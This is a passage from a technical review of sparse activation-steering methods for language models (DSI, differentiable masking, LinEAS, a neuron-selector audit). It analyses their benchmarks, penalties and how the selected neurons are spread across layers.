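Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They used six "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to come up with the answer, such as a country's capital or a verb's past tense, and six "extractive" tasks, in which it has to pick a word from the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list with two animals. The test prompts contain only the input, without instructions or solved examples, so they give the unsteered model little indication of the task.

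They compared DSI with function vectors, a dense method that averages the outputs of the attention heads most important for carrying out tasks and adds the result to the residual stream. They also tested DSI without refinement, using the top first-order neurons and a single tuned strength for all of them, and DSI without either refinement or robustified gradients. The table shows average accuracy.

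| Method | Abstractive: Llama | Abstractive: Qwen | Abstractive: Gemma | Extractive: Llama | Extractive: Qwen | Extractive: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Function vectors, best layer for each task | 0.57 | 0.33 | – | 0.63 | 0.43 | – |
| 64 neurons, raw gradients, no refinement | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 64 neurons, robustified gradients, no refinement | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
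| 64 neurons, full DSI | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, full DSI | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Sixty-four neurons are less than 0.1% of the candidates in each model. Increasing the number from 64 to the dimension of the residual stream raised average accuracy by at most 0.03. Accuracy varied more between tasks, and with 64 neurons it was 0.70 on the worst abstractive task for Qwen and Gemma.

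Ernst and colleagues conclude that refinement and robustified gradents both contribute consistently. The averages support this for refinement, which helped in all six columns, usually by 0.2 or more. Without refinement, robustified gradients did better than raw ones in three of the six columns and worse in the other three when 64 neurons were used, and did better in four columns with the larger sets. The experiment does not include refinement with raw gradients, so robustified gradients might matter more or less when refinement follows. It also does not separate the benefit of choosing better neurons from the benefit of giving each neuron its own strength, because the version without refinement lacks both.

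The comparison with function vectors does not isolate the effect of sparsity either, because DSI fits its strengths to the correct answers of each task, whereas a function vector is an average of recorded activations. Comparing function vectors with the unrefined first-order neurons is fairer, since those neurons have only one tuned strength. With robustified gradients, the 64 unrefined neurons still beat the best function vector by 0.09 to 0.22 in all four columns where both are available.

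For Qwen, Ernst and colleagues also varied the number of neurons from 1 to 256. They found that 4 to 32 neurons were enough to activate the behaviour across a range of tasks. Full DSI had the greatest advantage over the reduced versions when the set was small. Small sets also worked better when DSI could select neurons from all layers instead of one.

These accuracies count only the first token of the answer. A model that answered "New York" when asked for the capital of India would be marked correct if "New" were the first token of both "New York" and "New Delhi". The tasks also use abilities the models already have, since the models can do most of them after seeing ten solved examples. Accuracy on the chosen task does not measure damage to other abilities. Most tasks have 200 test prompts, so a single accuracy near 0.87 is uncertain by about ±0.05.

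DSI also loses much of attribution's speed advantage. Ten runs of up to 50 steps require as many as 500 updates, each with its own gradients, while a first-order ranking needs only one set of gradients. To apply DSI to free-form text on the AxBench benchmark, Ernst and colleagues reduced it to two random restarts and 30 steps.

### An audit of neuron selectors

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of ranking neurons. For each ranking, they removed neurons and measured the damage. They count each row of a weight matrix in the attention block or MLP as a neuron. Zeroing a row sets one coordinate of that matrix's output to zero at every token. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million such rows, including those that produce MLP units and those that write to the residual stream.

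If a ranking is right, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm and removing the highest-ranked should do a lot. Eswar and colleagues tested both orders on five models. The rankings included random order, average weight size, average absolute activation, and Wanda, which combines weights with the size of their inputs. They also included LRP, integrated gradients, and a combination of the two. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 16 steps between zero and the actual value to follow a curved response. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text after 30% of its rows are removed. The intact model scores 10.6.

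| Ranking | Lowest-ranked 30% removed | Highest-ranked 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Average absolute activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 | 1,540,000 |

A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Every perplexity in the right-hand column is higher than that, so the differences between them mean little. In the left-hand column, which is more informative, the attribution scores do far better. Removing only the 10% of rows that integrated gradients ranks lowest raised perplexity to 18, while removing the 10% with the lowest average activation raised it to 8,689.

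Part of this advantage comes from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues ran a control that removed the same number of rows from each layer as a given ranking did, but chose the rows at random. For integrated gradients, the control's perplexity was 1,301, against 98 for the actual ranking. For LRP, the control did better than the actual ranking, with a perplexity of 459 against 830, and it also did better on Qwen 3 8B. On this test, LRP was good at identifying layers from which rows can be removed, but no better than chance at picking the rows within them.

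The audit also shows that a reproducible ranking can be a bad one. A neuron's average activation is easy to measure precisely even if the neuron is irrelevant, so ranking by it barely changed when Eswar and colleagues used 8 text samples instead of 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994). LRP was the least stable of the rankings they checked, at 0.913.

The harder test was to make a model refuse harmful requests by removing rows that promote compliance. Eswar and colleagues took 64 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests and measured how strongly the model favoured opening tokens typical of refusals over those typical of compliance. Using LRP or integrated gradients, they estimated how much each row pushed towards compliance and ranked the rows within each layer. Each row's score was

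(rank on harmful requests) − (rank on harmless requests) − λ · (rank on ordinary text)

Subtracting harmless requests removes rows that promote compliance in general, and the last term protects rows that the model needs for ordinary language.

On hate-related requests, the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.49 to 0.82 with LRP and 0.84 with integrated gradients, while refusals of the matched harmless requests stayed below 0.02. Removing rows with high average activation lowered the refusal rate on hate-related requests to 0.12. In a re-run, LRP's rows gave refusal rates of 0.81 on hate and 0.93 on crime, compared with 0.27 and 0.26 for random rows from the same layers, so here LRP found the right rows as well as the right layers. Each headline rate is the best of 36 settings of λ and the number of rows, which inflates it somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

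The edits also harmed the model in ways that did not show up on the matched harmless requests. The refusal rate on requests that look harmful but aren't rose from about 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 0.22 to 0.34, from 0.51. Medical and legal requests required removing up to 10% of all rows, and at that level the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems.

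LRP and integrated gradients achieved these results with largely different rows. About 6% to 11% of the rows in each method's top 1% also appeared in the other's (a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6%). Both sets induced refusal, so neither is the only set of rows that controls it. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that the rows are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, and the two methods were about even on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

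### Detection scores that steer well

The audit's poor result for average absolute activation does not directly apply to the detection scores used for steering. AUROC and the difference in means, which the audit did not test, compare a neuron's activation on texts with and without the concept. Average absolute activation only measures how active the neuron is. A neuron that is always highly active would therefore rank near the top by average activation but have an AUROC of about 0.5.

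Redundancy also helps to explain why selecting neurons by a detection score can work even though the score does not measure their effect on the output. If many different sets of neurons can produce a behaviour, the selection only has to include one of them, and the experiments by Suau and colleagues showed that good detectors are more likely than random neurons to influence the output. For the same reason, a set that steers well does not have to contain the neurons that normally produce the behaviour, so little overlap with an attribution-based set does not prove that the selection went wrong.

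A method that selects neurons by detection may also owe its success to its other parts. GAPS, for example, also has a token-level rule that skips neurons whose current activation already fits the target examples. Fereidouni and colleagues tested this rule and the AUROC test separately on Gemma-3, adding each to CAST. The AUROC test lowered the toxicity rate slightly more, from 3.70% to 2.78%, compared with 3.06% for the token-level rule. For concepts such as "football", where the AUROC test had made suppression worse, the token-level rule alone cut references from 64.66% to 46.36% of the unsteered level.

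*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares the two kinds of score, though for SAE features instead of neurons. It selects one feature per concept, either by the feature's correlation with the concept or by attribution (gradient times activation), where the gradient comes from a classifier that reads the concept from the model's last layer. At similar strengths, the features chosen by attribution generally changed the classifier's output much more, but they were slightly less selective, with more effect on unrelated concepts. The larger effect is partly built in, because attribution selected features for their influence on that same classifier. Lower selectivity is a risk outside this experiment too, because a neuron that strongly affects the desired output may also affect many other outputs.

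A compromise is to select neurons by detection and then check them by intervening. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) trains boosted decision trees to predict sentiment from activations, keeps every neuron that improves the predictions, and compares steering those neurons with random baselines. In such a check, if the selected neurons lie mostly in a few influential layers, random neurons from the whole model will look worse even when the selection within those layers is no better than chance, as it was for LRP in the audit's perplexity test. Drawing as many random neurons from each layer as were selected there avoids this.

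## Learning the set with a sparsity penalty

A score rates each neuron before anyone has decided how far to push it or which other neurons to push with it. DSI corrects for this by revising a set chosen by score. The set can also be learned without a score, by training an intervention that may change any neuron, with a penalty that drives most of the changes to exactly zero. The support is the set of neurons that the intervention still changes at the end of training.

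### Differentiable masking

In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons that determine whether a model predicts a singular or a plural verb. Their model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since replaced, and the neurons were its 1,300 hidden units. They could not try every combination, because 1,300 units form about 118 billion sets of four.

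Instead, they trained a mask m with one entry per unit, which is 1 if the intervention changes the unit and 0 if it doesn't. The steered hidden state is

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and b holds a learned replacement value for each unit. If h = (0.2, −0.6, 0.4), m = (0, 1, 0) and the second entry of b is 0.5, the result is (0.2, 0.5, 0.4). Earlier studies had set units to zero, but zero doesn't necessarily switch off whatever a unit does. The learned values show why this matters: the intervention sets unit 776 to −1.00 to get a singular verb and to 0.52 to get a plural one, so zero lies between the two.

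Training minimises the probability of the verb form the model originally preferred, divided by the probability of the other form. A ratio below 1 means the intervention has flipped the model's choice. The number of changed units must also stay under a limit, which is difficult for gradient-based training because the count stays constant until a mask entry jumps from 0 to 1. De Cao and colleagues therefore let each entry vary randomly between 0 and 1 during training, using the Hard Concrete distribution, which gives positive probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1. Training can then adjust the probabilities smoothly. It also penalises each changed unit, and increases that penalty for as long as the mask exceeds the limit. A further term penalises changes to the model's predictions at other positions in the sentence.

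Changing the hidden state only at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases, using 5 units. A similar test of whether the model continues a sentence about a profession with "he" or "she" succeeded in 95.8% of cases, using an average of 5.7 units. Changing the hidden state at every word raised these figures to 99.3% and 100% with only 3.3 units, but on the verb task it more than doubled the disturbance to the model's other predictions.

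REINFORCE, the usual alternative for yes-or-no choices, estimates gradients by sampling masks. With the same limit on units, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find 6 units that worked in 87.6% of cases, while differentiable masking took half an hour to find 4.3 units that worked in 92.3%. With a looser limit, REINFORCE reached 100% but needed 20 units.

The learned set varied between runs. In 25 runs of the every-word version, three units appeared every time, and three others appeared in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs. An earlier study that tested units one at a time had already identified one of these less frequent units, 988. So a unit can affect the behaviour and still be missing from a learned set, because the penalty discourages including a unit whose effect others already produce.

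Differentiable masking requires specifying which word should become more likely and which should become less likely. This works for verb agreement, but toxicity has no single wrong word to specify.

### Matching distributions of activations

LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) needs only a set of source texts and a set of target texts, which don't have to be paired. Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, and presented it at NeurIPS later that year as *LinEAS*. All figures below are from the preprint.

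For each neuron, LinEAS learns a scale ω and a shift b, and replaces the activation z with

ωz + b

The intervention leaves a neuron unchanged if ω = 1 and b = 0, so the support is the set of neurons with ω ≠ 1 or b ≠ 0. Several of the interventions described earlier are special cases. Adding a steering vector keeps ω at 1 and sets b to αv. AurA and SADI both keep b at 0, but AurA lowers ω and SADI sets it to 1 + δ.

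The neurons in the main experiments are coordinates of the outputs of a layer's normalisation steps. In Qwen-7B, these outputs are the normalised copy of the residual stream that the MLP takes as input. In Gemma2-2B, which has more normalisation steps, they are what each attention block and MLP adds to the stream.

Training pushes the distribution of each neuron's activations on source texts toward the distribution of its activations on target texts. The mismatch is measured by the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is calculated by sorting the n source activations and the n target activations, pairing them by rank, and averaging the squared differences. For example, if a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on three source texts and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three target texts, the squared distance is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.037. Shifting the source activations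 by −0.1 gives both sets the same average but only reduces the squared distance to about 0.027, because the source activations are still too spread out. Scaling the original source activations by 0.5 and then shifting them by 0.15 gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which reduces the distance to zero.

The loss sums these squared distances over all neurons and all steered layers. It treats each neuron separately, so it ignores how neurons vary together. Two neurons might always be active together on target texts and never together on source texts, but the loss would not reflect this if each neuron's own distribution matched. This simplification is reasonable because a few dozen texts are far too few to estimate joint distributions over thousands of neurons.

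Lin-AcT, an earlier method by the same lead author, uses the same kind of map and the same distance as LinEAS. It fits each layer's map separately with a formula, working through the model in order and recomputing the activations after adding each map. Later maps can therefore correct for earlier ones, but each map is fitted without regard to its effect on later layers. LinEAS includes these effects by training all the maps together with backpropagation. Suppose neurons A and B in layer 5 both average 0.3 too low on source texts. Raising A also brings several neurons in layer 6 closer to their targets, while raising B pushes some of them further away. This difference wouldn't affect how Lin-AcT fits the maps for A and B, but LinEAS would tend to raise A further than B, and might not raise B at all.

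This makes the selection partly causal, because a neuron's effect on later layers counts. But the loss doesn't measure the text the model writes. If a neuron's activations differ between the two sets of texts, LinEAS could reduce the loss by correcting that difference, even if the neuron affects nothing downstream.

### The sparse group lasso

Without a penalty, LinEAS changes practically every neuron. To make the intervention sparse, Rodríguez and colleagues add γ(λ₁R₁ + λ_G·R_G) to the loss, where

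R₁ = Σ over layers of (‖ω − 1‖₁ + ‖b‖₁)

R_G = Σ over layers of √d · (‖ω − 1‖₂ + ‖b‖₂)

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and ‖·‖₂ is the vector's ordinary length. R₁ removes individual neurons, R_G removes whole layers, and γ sets their combined strength. Statisticians call this combination of penalties the sparse group lasso.

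R₁ produces exact zeros because its slope doesn't decrease as an entry shrinks toward zero. The slope of |b| is 1 at b = 0.5 and still 1 at b = 0.001, so a small shift remains only if it improves the match by more than it adds to the penalty. A penalty on b² would leave thousands of tiny shifts in place because its slope, 2b, approaches zero as b does. R_G applies the same kind of penalty to the length of a layer's vector of shifts and to the length of its vector of scale changes, so it can set all the entries in a vector to zero at once. LinEAS leaves a layer unchanged only if both vectors are zero.

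Each training step begins with an ordinary gradient update, which almost never lands on exactly zero. Two corrections follow. The first, soft-thresholding, moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount τ and sets it to zero if it would cross over:

sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0)

A layer with three neurons might have shifts of (0.30, −0.05, 0.02) after the gradient update. Soft-thresholding by 0.1 leaves (0.20, 0, 0). The group correction then multiplies this vector by 1 − τ/ℓ, where τ is the group threshold and ℓ is the vector's length, or by zero if that factor is negative. Here ℓ is 0.20, so a τ of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.75 and reduces the remaining shift to 0.15. If soft-thresholding had left (0.03, 0.03, 0) instead, the length would have been about 0.042, which is below the threshold, and the group correction would have removed all the layer's shifts.

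A neuron that drops out returns to the support if a later gradient update moves its shift away from zero by more than the thresholds subtract. As in DSI, the set of neurons and the sizes of their shifts are learned together, but here the researcher chooses γ, and the number of neurons results from that choice.

Suppose a single layer is trained on its own, with every scale ω fixed at 1. If a neuron's target average exceeds its source average by D, its contribution to the loss is (D − b)² plus a constant, and the penalty adds c|b| for some constant c. The best b is D soft-thresholded by c/2, so b is nonzero exactly when the difference in means is larger than c/2 in absolute value. In this simple case, the lasso reproduces the ranking by difference in means. Anything LinEAS adds to that ranking must come from the scales, the group term and the joint training across layers.

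### Shrinkage

As a side effect, the lasso also shrinks the shifts of the neurons it keeps. In the single-layer case, with D = 0.30 and a threshold of 0.1, it keeps the neuron but reduces its shift to 0.20, which leaves a third of the difference uncorrected. A penalty strong enough to remove more neurons also shrinks the remaining shifts more. De Cao and colleagues avoid this problem because they limit the number of changed units, so a large change counts the same as a small one.

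The usual remedy in regression is refitting, which means training the nonzero parameters again without the penalty while the others stay at zero. In the example, refitting would return the shift to 0.30 and leave the dropped neurons alone. Rodríguez and colleagues considered refitting, saw no improvement and left it out. They don't explain why it didn't help. The shrinkage may have been useful. With 32 texts of each kind, the two averages of an uninformative neuron with standard deviation s typically differ by about s/4 by chance. Pulling every shift towards zero removes some of that noise from the informative neurons too.

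### Toxicity from 32 examples of each kind

For the main comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each method 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw. They trained LinEAS for 1,000 steps with γ = 0, so these results are for dense steering and measure only the value of joint training.

They compared it with Lin-AcT and with ITI-C, which trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and then shifts activations at right angles to the classifier's boundary. They also included a deliberately strong competitor, a small add-on to the model's weights trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward came from the same toxicity classifier that was later used to score the results. The table gives the percentage of continuations that this classifier labelled toxic, on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET),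 a harder test.

| Model | Test | No steering | ITI-C | Lin-AcT | LinEAS, dense | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | RTP | 3.00 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-1.5B | TET | 23.09 | 18.16 | 13.88 | 12.70 | 7.94 |
| Gemma2-2B | RTP | 4.00 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Gemma2-2B | TET | 13.39 | 7.15 | 7.76 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek-7B | RTP | 4.30 | 2.83 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.97 |
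| DeepSeek-7B | TET | 18.62 | 15.18 | 11.08 | 12.09 | 5.07 |
| Qwen-7B | RTP | 3.92 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| Qwen-7B | TET | 25.16 | 20.68 | 16.04 | 15.39 | 6.59 |

LinEAS beat Lin-AcT on three of the four models, but only the result for Gemma2-2B is decisive. On Qwen-7B, the difference on TET (15.39 against 16.04) is smaller than the standard deviation of Lin-AcT's results (0.95). The Gemma2-2B comparison is not quite equal either, because Rodríguez and colleagues used the type of layer output that suited each method best, which gave LinEAS twice as many neurons to steer as Lin-AcT. They report that LinEAS depends much less than the other two methods on choosing the right type of output, which matters to anyone who can't try them all.

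The LinEAS paper describes its method as often on a par with reinforcement learning. This is fair for the two smaller models on RTP and roughly fair for Gemma2-2B on TET. On the other three models, reinforcement learning left far less toxicity on TET, and less than half as much in the two 7B models. Some of this advantage may be an artefact, because a model trained on a classifier's scores can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

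LinEAS had small side effects. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by less than 0.7 on every model, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Adding an ordinary difference-in-means vector at every layer did much worse. In DeepSeek-7B it cut the toxicity rate on RTP to 0.07% but raised perplexity from 8.49 to over 1,000, and the model no longer wrote sensible text. Putting "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before the prompt raised Qwen-7B's toxicity rate on RTP from 3.92% to 6.80%.

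Joint training takes longer than fitting each layer with a formula. Fitting took 4 seconds for ITI-C and 16 for Lin-AcT, compared with 564 for LinEAS and 5,940 for reinforcement learning. Nine minutes is manageable, but LinEAS also has to backpropagate through the whole model, which the two faster methods avoid.

### How few neurons are enough

Rodríguez and colleagues then tested the penalty on Qwen-7B, raising γ in steps from 0 to 0.1 and repeating the sweep with three random seeds. At γ = 0 the support was about 100% of the neurons. They could shrink it to about 1%, or about 1,000 of the around 100,000 neurons LinEAS steers in this model, and keep the same reduction in toxicity. With still smaller supports, the intervention began to lose its effect. A sweep with 1,024 sentences of each kind led to similar conclusions.

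Perplexity and MMLU accuracy both improved at 1% support, which is consistent with the argument that steering uninformative neurons only does harm. However, there was little harm to undo, since dense LinEAS had only raised Qwen-7B's perplexity from 10.67 to 10.83 and lowered its MMLU accuracy from 74.26% to 73.56%. The 0.16 increase in perplexity is smaller than the dense version's standard deviation of 0.25. The 0.70-point drop in MMLU accuracy is better established, at ten times the standard deviation.

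Training length also mattered. After 100 steps the maps had barely reduced toxicity, while training for 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model. Rodríguez and colleagues attributed this damage to overfitting.

Shrinkage makes the sweep harder to interpret. A larger γ leaves fewer neurons in the support and also shrinks the changes to those that remain, so the improvement in MMLU could come from either the smaller changes or the smaller set. Running the dense version at reduced strength would help to separate the two effects. If it could reach the same MMLU score only by giving up some of the reduction in toxicity, the smaller set would explain the improvement.

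The sweep also compares only versions of LinEAS. It shows that about 1,000 well-chosen neurons are enough to match the dense version, but not that training chooses better neurons than ranking them by a score would. Testing that would require training scales and shifts for only the 1,000 neurons with the highest AUROC or attribution scores, then comparing the results with those of LinEAS.

### Steering towards two concepts at once

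A small support might also make it easier to combine interventions. When two maps act on the same neuron, the result usually depends on their order. If the map for "football" turns z into 0.5z + 0.2 and the map for "elephant" turns it into z + 0.4, applying football first gives 0.5z + 0.6, and applying elephant first gives 0.5z + 0.4. If the supports don't overlap, no neuron receives more than one map, so this interference disappears, though the two sets of neurons can still affect each other through later layers.

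Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-2B with five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They had a larger model write 50 sentences about each concept and 50 about nothing in particular, and trained a separate map from the general sentences to each concept. They then applied the maps in pairs, had Gemma2-2B continue "Once upon a time" 200 times, and asked Qwen-7B-Instruct which concepts appeared.

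With a single map, Lin-AcT did better than LinEAS, producing the concept with probability 0.82 compared with 0.73 for dense LinEAS. Adding the sparsity penalty to LinEAS lowered its probability slightly. LinEAS did better with two maps. Both concepts appeared together with probability 0.013 with Lin-AcT, 0.16 with dense LinEAS, and 0.19 with LinEAS and the full sparse group lasso.

Most of the fifteenfold improvement over Lin-AcT therefore does not depend on sparsity. Switching from Lin-AcT to dense LinEAS accounts for 0.147 of the total rise of 0.177, or 83%, and adding the sparsity penalty accounts for the remaining 0.03. Joint training is the most likely reason for the first gain, since both methods fit the same kind of map to the same kind of distance. The second gain is small and may not be reliable, because five concepts make only ten pairs, and a rise of 0.3 on one pair would produce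 it.

Even at 0.19, the combined maps failed about four times in five. Prompting Gemma2-2B to mention both concepts succeeded 17% of the time. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the prompt has an advantage because it names the concepts, while the maps had to learn each one from 50 example sentences.

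## How the selected neurons are spread across layers

Fereidouni and colleagues chose which layer GAPS would steer before they scored any neurons. LinEAS and DSI can select neurons from any layer, and they select many in some layers and almost none in others. This distribution depends on the selection rule and the score as well as on where the model handles the concept. Either the rule or the score can produce a clear pattern even if the concept is equally present in every layer.

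### Density and share

Let k be the number of selected neurons in a layer, d the number of candidates in that layer, and K the size of the whole support. Then

layer density = k/d

share of the support = k/K

Density is the fraction of a layer's candidate neurons that the intervention changes, and share is the fraction of all the changed neurons that are in that layer. If every layer has the same number of candidates, ranking the layers of a single support by density or by share gives the same order. Between supports of different sizes, however, a layer's density and share can change in opposite directions. Suppose an intervention changes 2,000 neurons, 400 of them in a layer with 2,304 candidates, so the layer's density is 17% and its share is 20%. A stronger penalty then cuts the support to 200 neurons, 100 of them in that layer. Its density falls to 4% while its share rises to 50%. A plot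 of shares would make the layer seem more important, although the intervention now changes only a quarter as many of its neurons.

Shares can also mislead when the candidates include several kinds of neuron. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP units and 4,096 attention-head output coordinates, so about 78% of a random selection from both would be MLP units. A 78% share is therefore not evidence that the MLPs matter more.

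Neither measure accounts for how far each neuron is shifted, so ten neurons shifted by 0.01 count ten times as much as one neuron shifted by 1.

### Rules for dividing the support

The simplest rule is a fixed quota, such as the top eight neurons in each of 32 layers. Every layer then contributes the same number of neurons, so their distribution across layers contains no information about the concept. A quota prevents layers with generally high scores from dominating the selected set, but it also includes neurons from layers where even the best candidate has little effect and excludes good candidates from other layers. Steering a single layer is an extreme form of quota in which all the selected neurons come from that layer.

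SADI and DSI rank candidates from all layers together, so no layer has a fixed quota. This makes the best use of a limited number of neurons if scores are comparable across layers. If they aren't, one layer can fill the top of the ranking for reasons unrelated to the concept.

LinEAS's group penalty doesn't fix the number of neurons per layer in advance, but the first neuron in a layer adds more to the penalty than later ones do. This is because the penalty depends on the length of the layer's vector of shifts. Leaving out constant factors, one neuron with a shift of 0.3 adds 0.30. A second neuron with the same shift increases the length to √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so it adds only 0.12, and a third adds 0.10. In an unused layer, any of them would add 0.30. Training therefore tends to add neurons to layers that already have some, and the selected neurons can end up concentrated in a few layers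 even when others would have worked equally well.

### Comparing scores between layers

Suppose a neuron in an early layer has a mean difference of 0.4 between the two sets of texts and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each set, while a neuron in a late layer has a mean difference of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4.0. Ranking by raw difference puts the late neuron first by a factor of five. The standardised differences are 2 and 0.5, which put the early neuron first by a factor of four. If each layer has a hundred such neurons and the support holds a hundred, then for the same model and concept, ranking by raw difference selects only neurons from the late layer, and ranking by standardised difference selects only neurons from the early one.

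One way to check whether a score is comparable between layers is to multiply a neuron's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. This doesn't change the model's output, so it shouldn't change the neuron's score.

- The difference in means becomes ten times as large, so it fails.
- The standardised difference and AUROC do not change, because they don't depend on the activation's units.
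- Gradient times change does not change either, because the gradient shrinks to a tenth while the change in activation grows tenfold.
- An L1 penalty on shifts, as in LinEAS, fails. The neuron now needs a shift ten times as large, but correcting it reduces the squared distance a hundred times as much, so the neuron is more likely to stay in the support.

A score can pass this test and still not be fully comparable across layers. Two neurons with an AUROC of 0.8, one in layer 3 and one in layer 30, are equally good detectors but may have very different effects on the output. Attribution scores all measure the change in a logit, but their errors may still vary with depth, because an early neuron's effect passes through more nonlinear layers before reaching the output.

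Ranking neurons within each layer, as Eswar and colleagues did in their refusal test, removes differences in scale between layers. But it also gives the best neuron in a useless layer the same rank as the best neuron in a crucial one, so it has the same weakness as a quota.

SADI took most of its hidden-state coordinates from the final layer, probably because it ranks them by raw difference in activation. Residual stream activations usually get larger with depth, so this ranking would favour late layers even if a concept were equally easy to detect throughout the model.

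### LinEAS: the same layers for five concepts

The LinEAS preprint, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, plots each layer's share of the selected neurons for the five Gemma2-2B concepts from the test of combined maps, such as "night" and "elephant". The neurons are coordinates of the normalised MLP outputs, 2,304 in each layer. A few layers recur across the five concepts, but the penalty affects which ones. Settings that keep only a few neurons per layer tend to select layers 14 to 16, just past the middle of the model, while those that keep many neurons in each chosen layer tend to select layers 5, 8 and 9.

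Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that some layer positions are crucial whatever the concept. The recurrence of these positions across the five maps partly supports this, but all five maps started from the same 50 general sentences, so any quirk of those sentences would affect every map in the same way. Training each map from its own set of general sentences would remove this problem. The concepts are also all everyday nouns, so the maps provide little evidence about tone, grammar or refusal.

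The effect of the penalty is a stronger reason to doubt that particular layers are crucial. When the penalty changed, the favoured layers moved from the middle of the network to roughly the first third, even though the model, texts and concepts stayed the same. One possible reason is that the loss adds up mismatches in all the steered layers, so a correction in layer 5 can also reduce the mismatch in every later layer. A large penalty on each additional layer would then favour early layers. A penalty mainly on each neuron may instead favour shifting a few neurons in layers where the difference is concentrated. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test this explanation.

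### DSI: late layers on AxBench

AxBench takes its concepts from short descriptions of SAE features. Ernst and colleagues used 500 concepts for Gemma-2 2B and another 500 for Gemma-2 9B, all from layer 20. Each concept came with 72 replies that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept and 72 replies from an unsteered model. DSI searched for the attention-head neurons that most increased the probability of the GPT-4o-mini replies. The steered model answered ten instructions, and Ernst and colleagues used five answers to set the steering strength and scored the other five.

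DSI scored about as well as recent dense methods when it used as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (2,304 in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model). Limiting it to 1,024 neurons made little difference. Smaller sets scored lower, though 64 neurons still matched the dense baselines. Sets this small lost less on the twelve short-answer tasks than on AxBench, perhaps because those tasks needed only one correct token, while AxBench scores the whole reply.

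Ernst and colleagues examined interventions on 256 neurons in the 9B model, using only the 150 text concepts that scored above 0.75 out of 2. Most of the neurons were in the late-middle and late layers, and almost none were in the first third of the model. The analysis left out the concepts that DSI steered poorly, so it cannot show whether the neurons selected for those concepts were in the wrong layers.

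The spread across layers was very similar for different concepts, partly because many of the neurons were the same. Ernst and colleagues found 81 neurons that each appeared in more than 80% of the interventions. The average intervention therefore included at least 65 of them, about a quarter of its 256 neurons. Two random sets of 256 from the model's roughly 172,000 attention-head neurons would usually share none.

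Ernst and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons support processes that coordinate the expression of any concept. But these neurons may simply move Gemma towards GPT-4o-mini's general style. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target replies for every concept, and DSI's objective rewards raising the probability of every token in them, including the many unrelated to the concept. A neuron that made Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini would therefore help with all 150 concepts. Running DSI on GPT-4o-mini replies that contain no particular concept would test this. If it selected the same 81 neurons, they would be style neurons, and the layer profile of the remaining neurons would be more informative.

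The neurons that differ between concepts seem to reflect meaning. Ernst and colleagues grouped the concepts by how much their neuron sets overlapped, without using the descriptions, and obtained 26 clusters covering 135 of the 150 concepts. One cluster contains four kinds of personal difficulty, including vulnerability, stigma and loss. Another contains music, food, social gatherings and casinos. The largest cluster is much less coherent. Its 14 concepts include real estate, past-tense verbs, cities, and "big data technologies and hadron physics".

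The coherence of the clusters was judged by reading them, and people are good at finding themes in small clusters. Rodríguez and colleagues made a more objective comparison with LinEAS. They found that the similarity between two concepts' interventions correlated with human ratings of how related the concepts were. The correlation was strong when the interventions were sparse.

### One layer or many

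If most useful neurons lie in a band of layers, a single layer from that band might be enough for steering. Ernst and colleagues tested single-layer steering on their twelve tasks by restricting DSI to the layer one-third of the way through each model. This was effective with 64 or more neurons. With fewer neurons, spreading them over the whole model gave substantially higher accuracy than using one layer.

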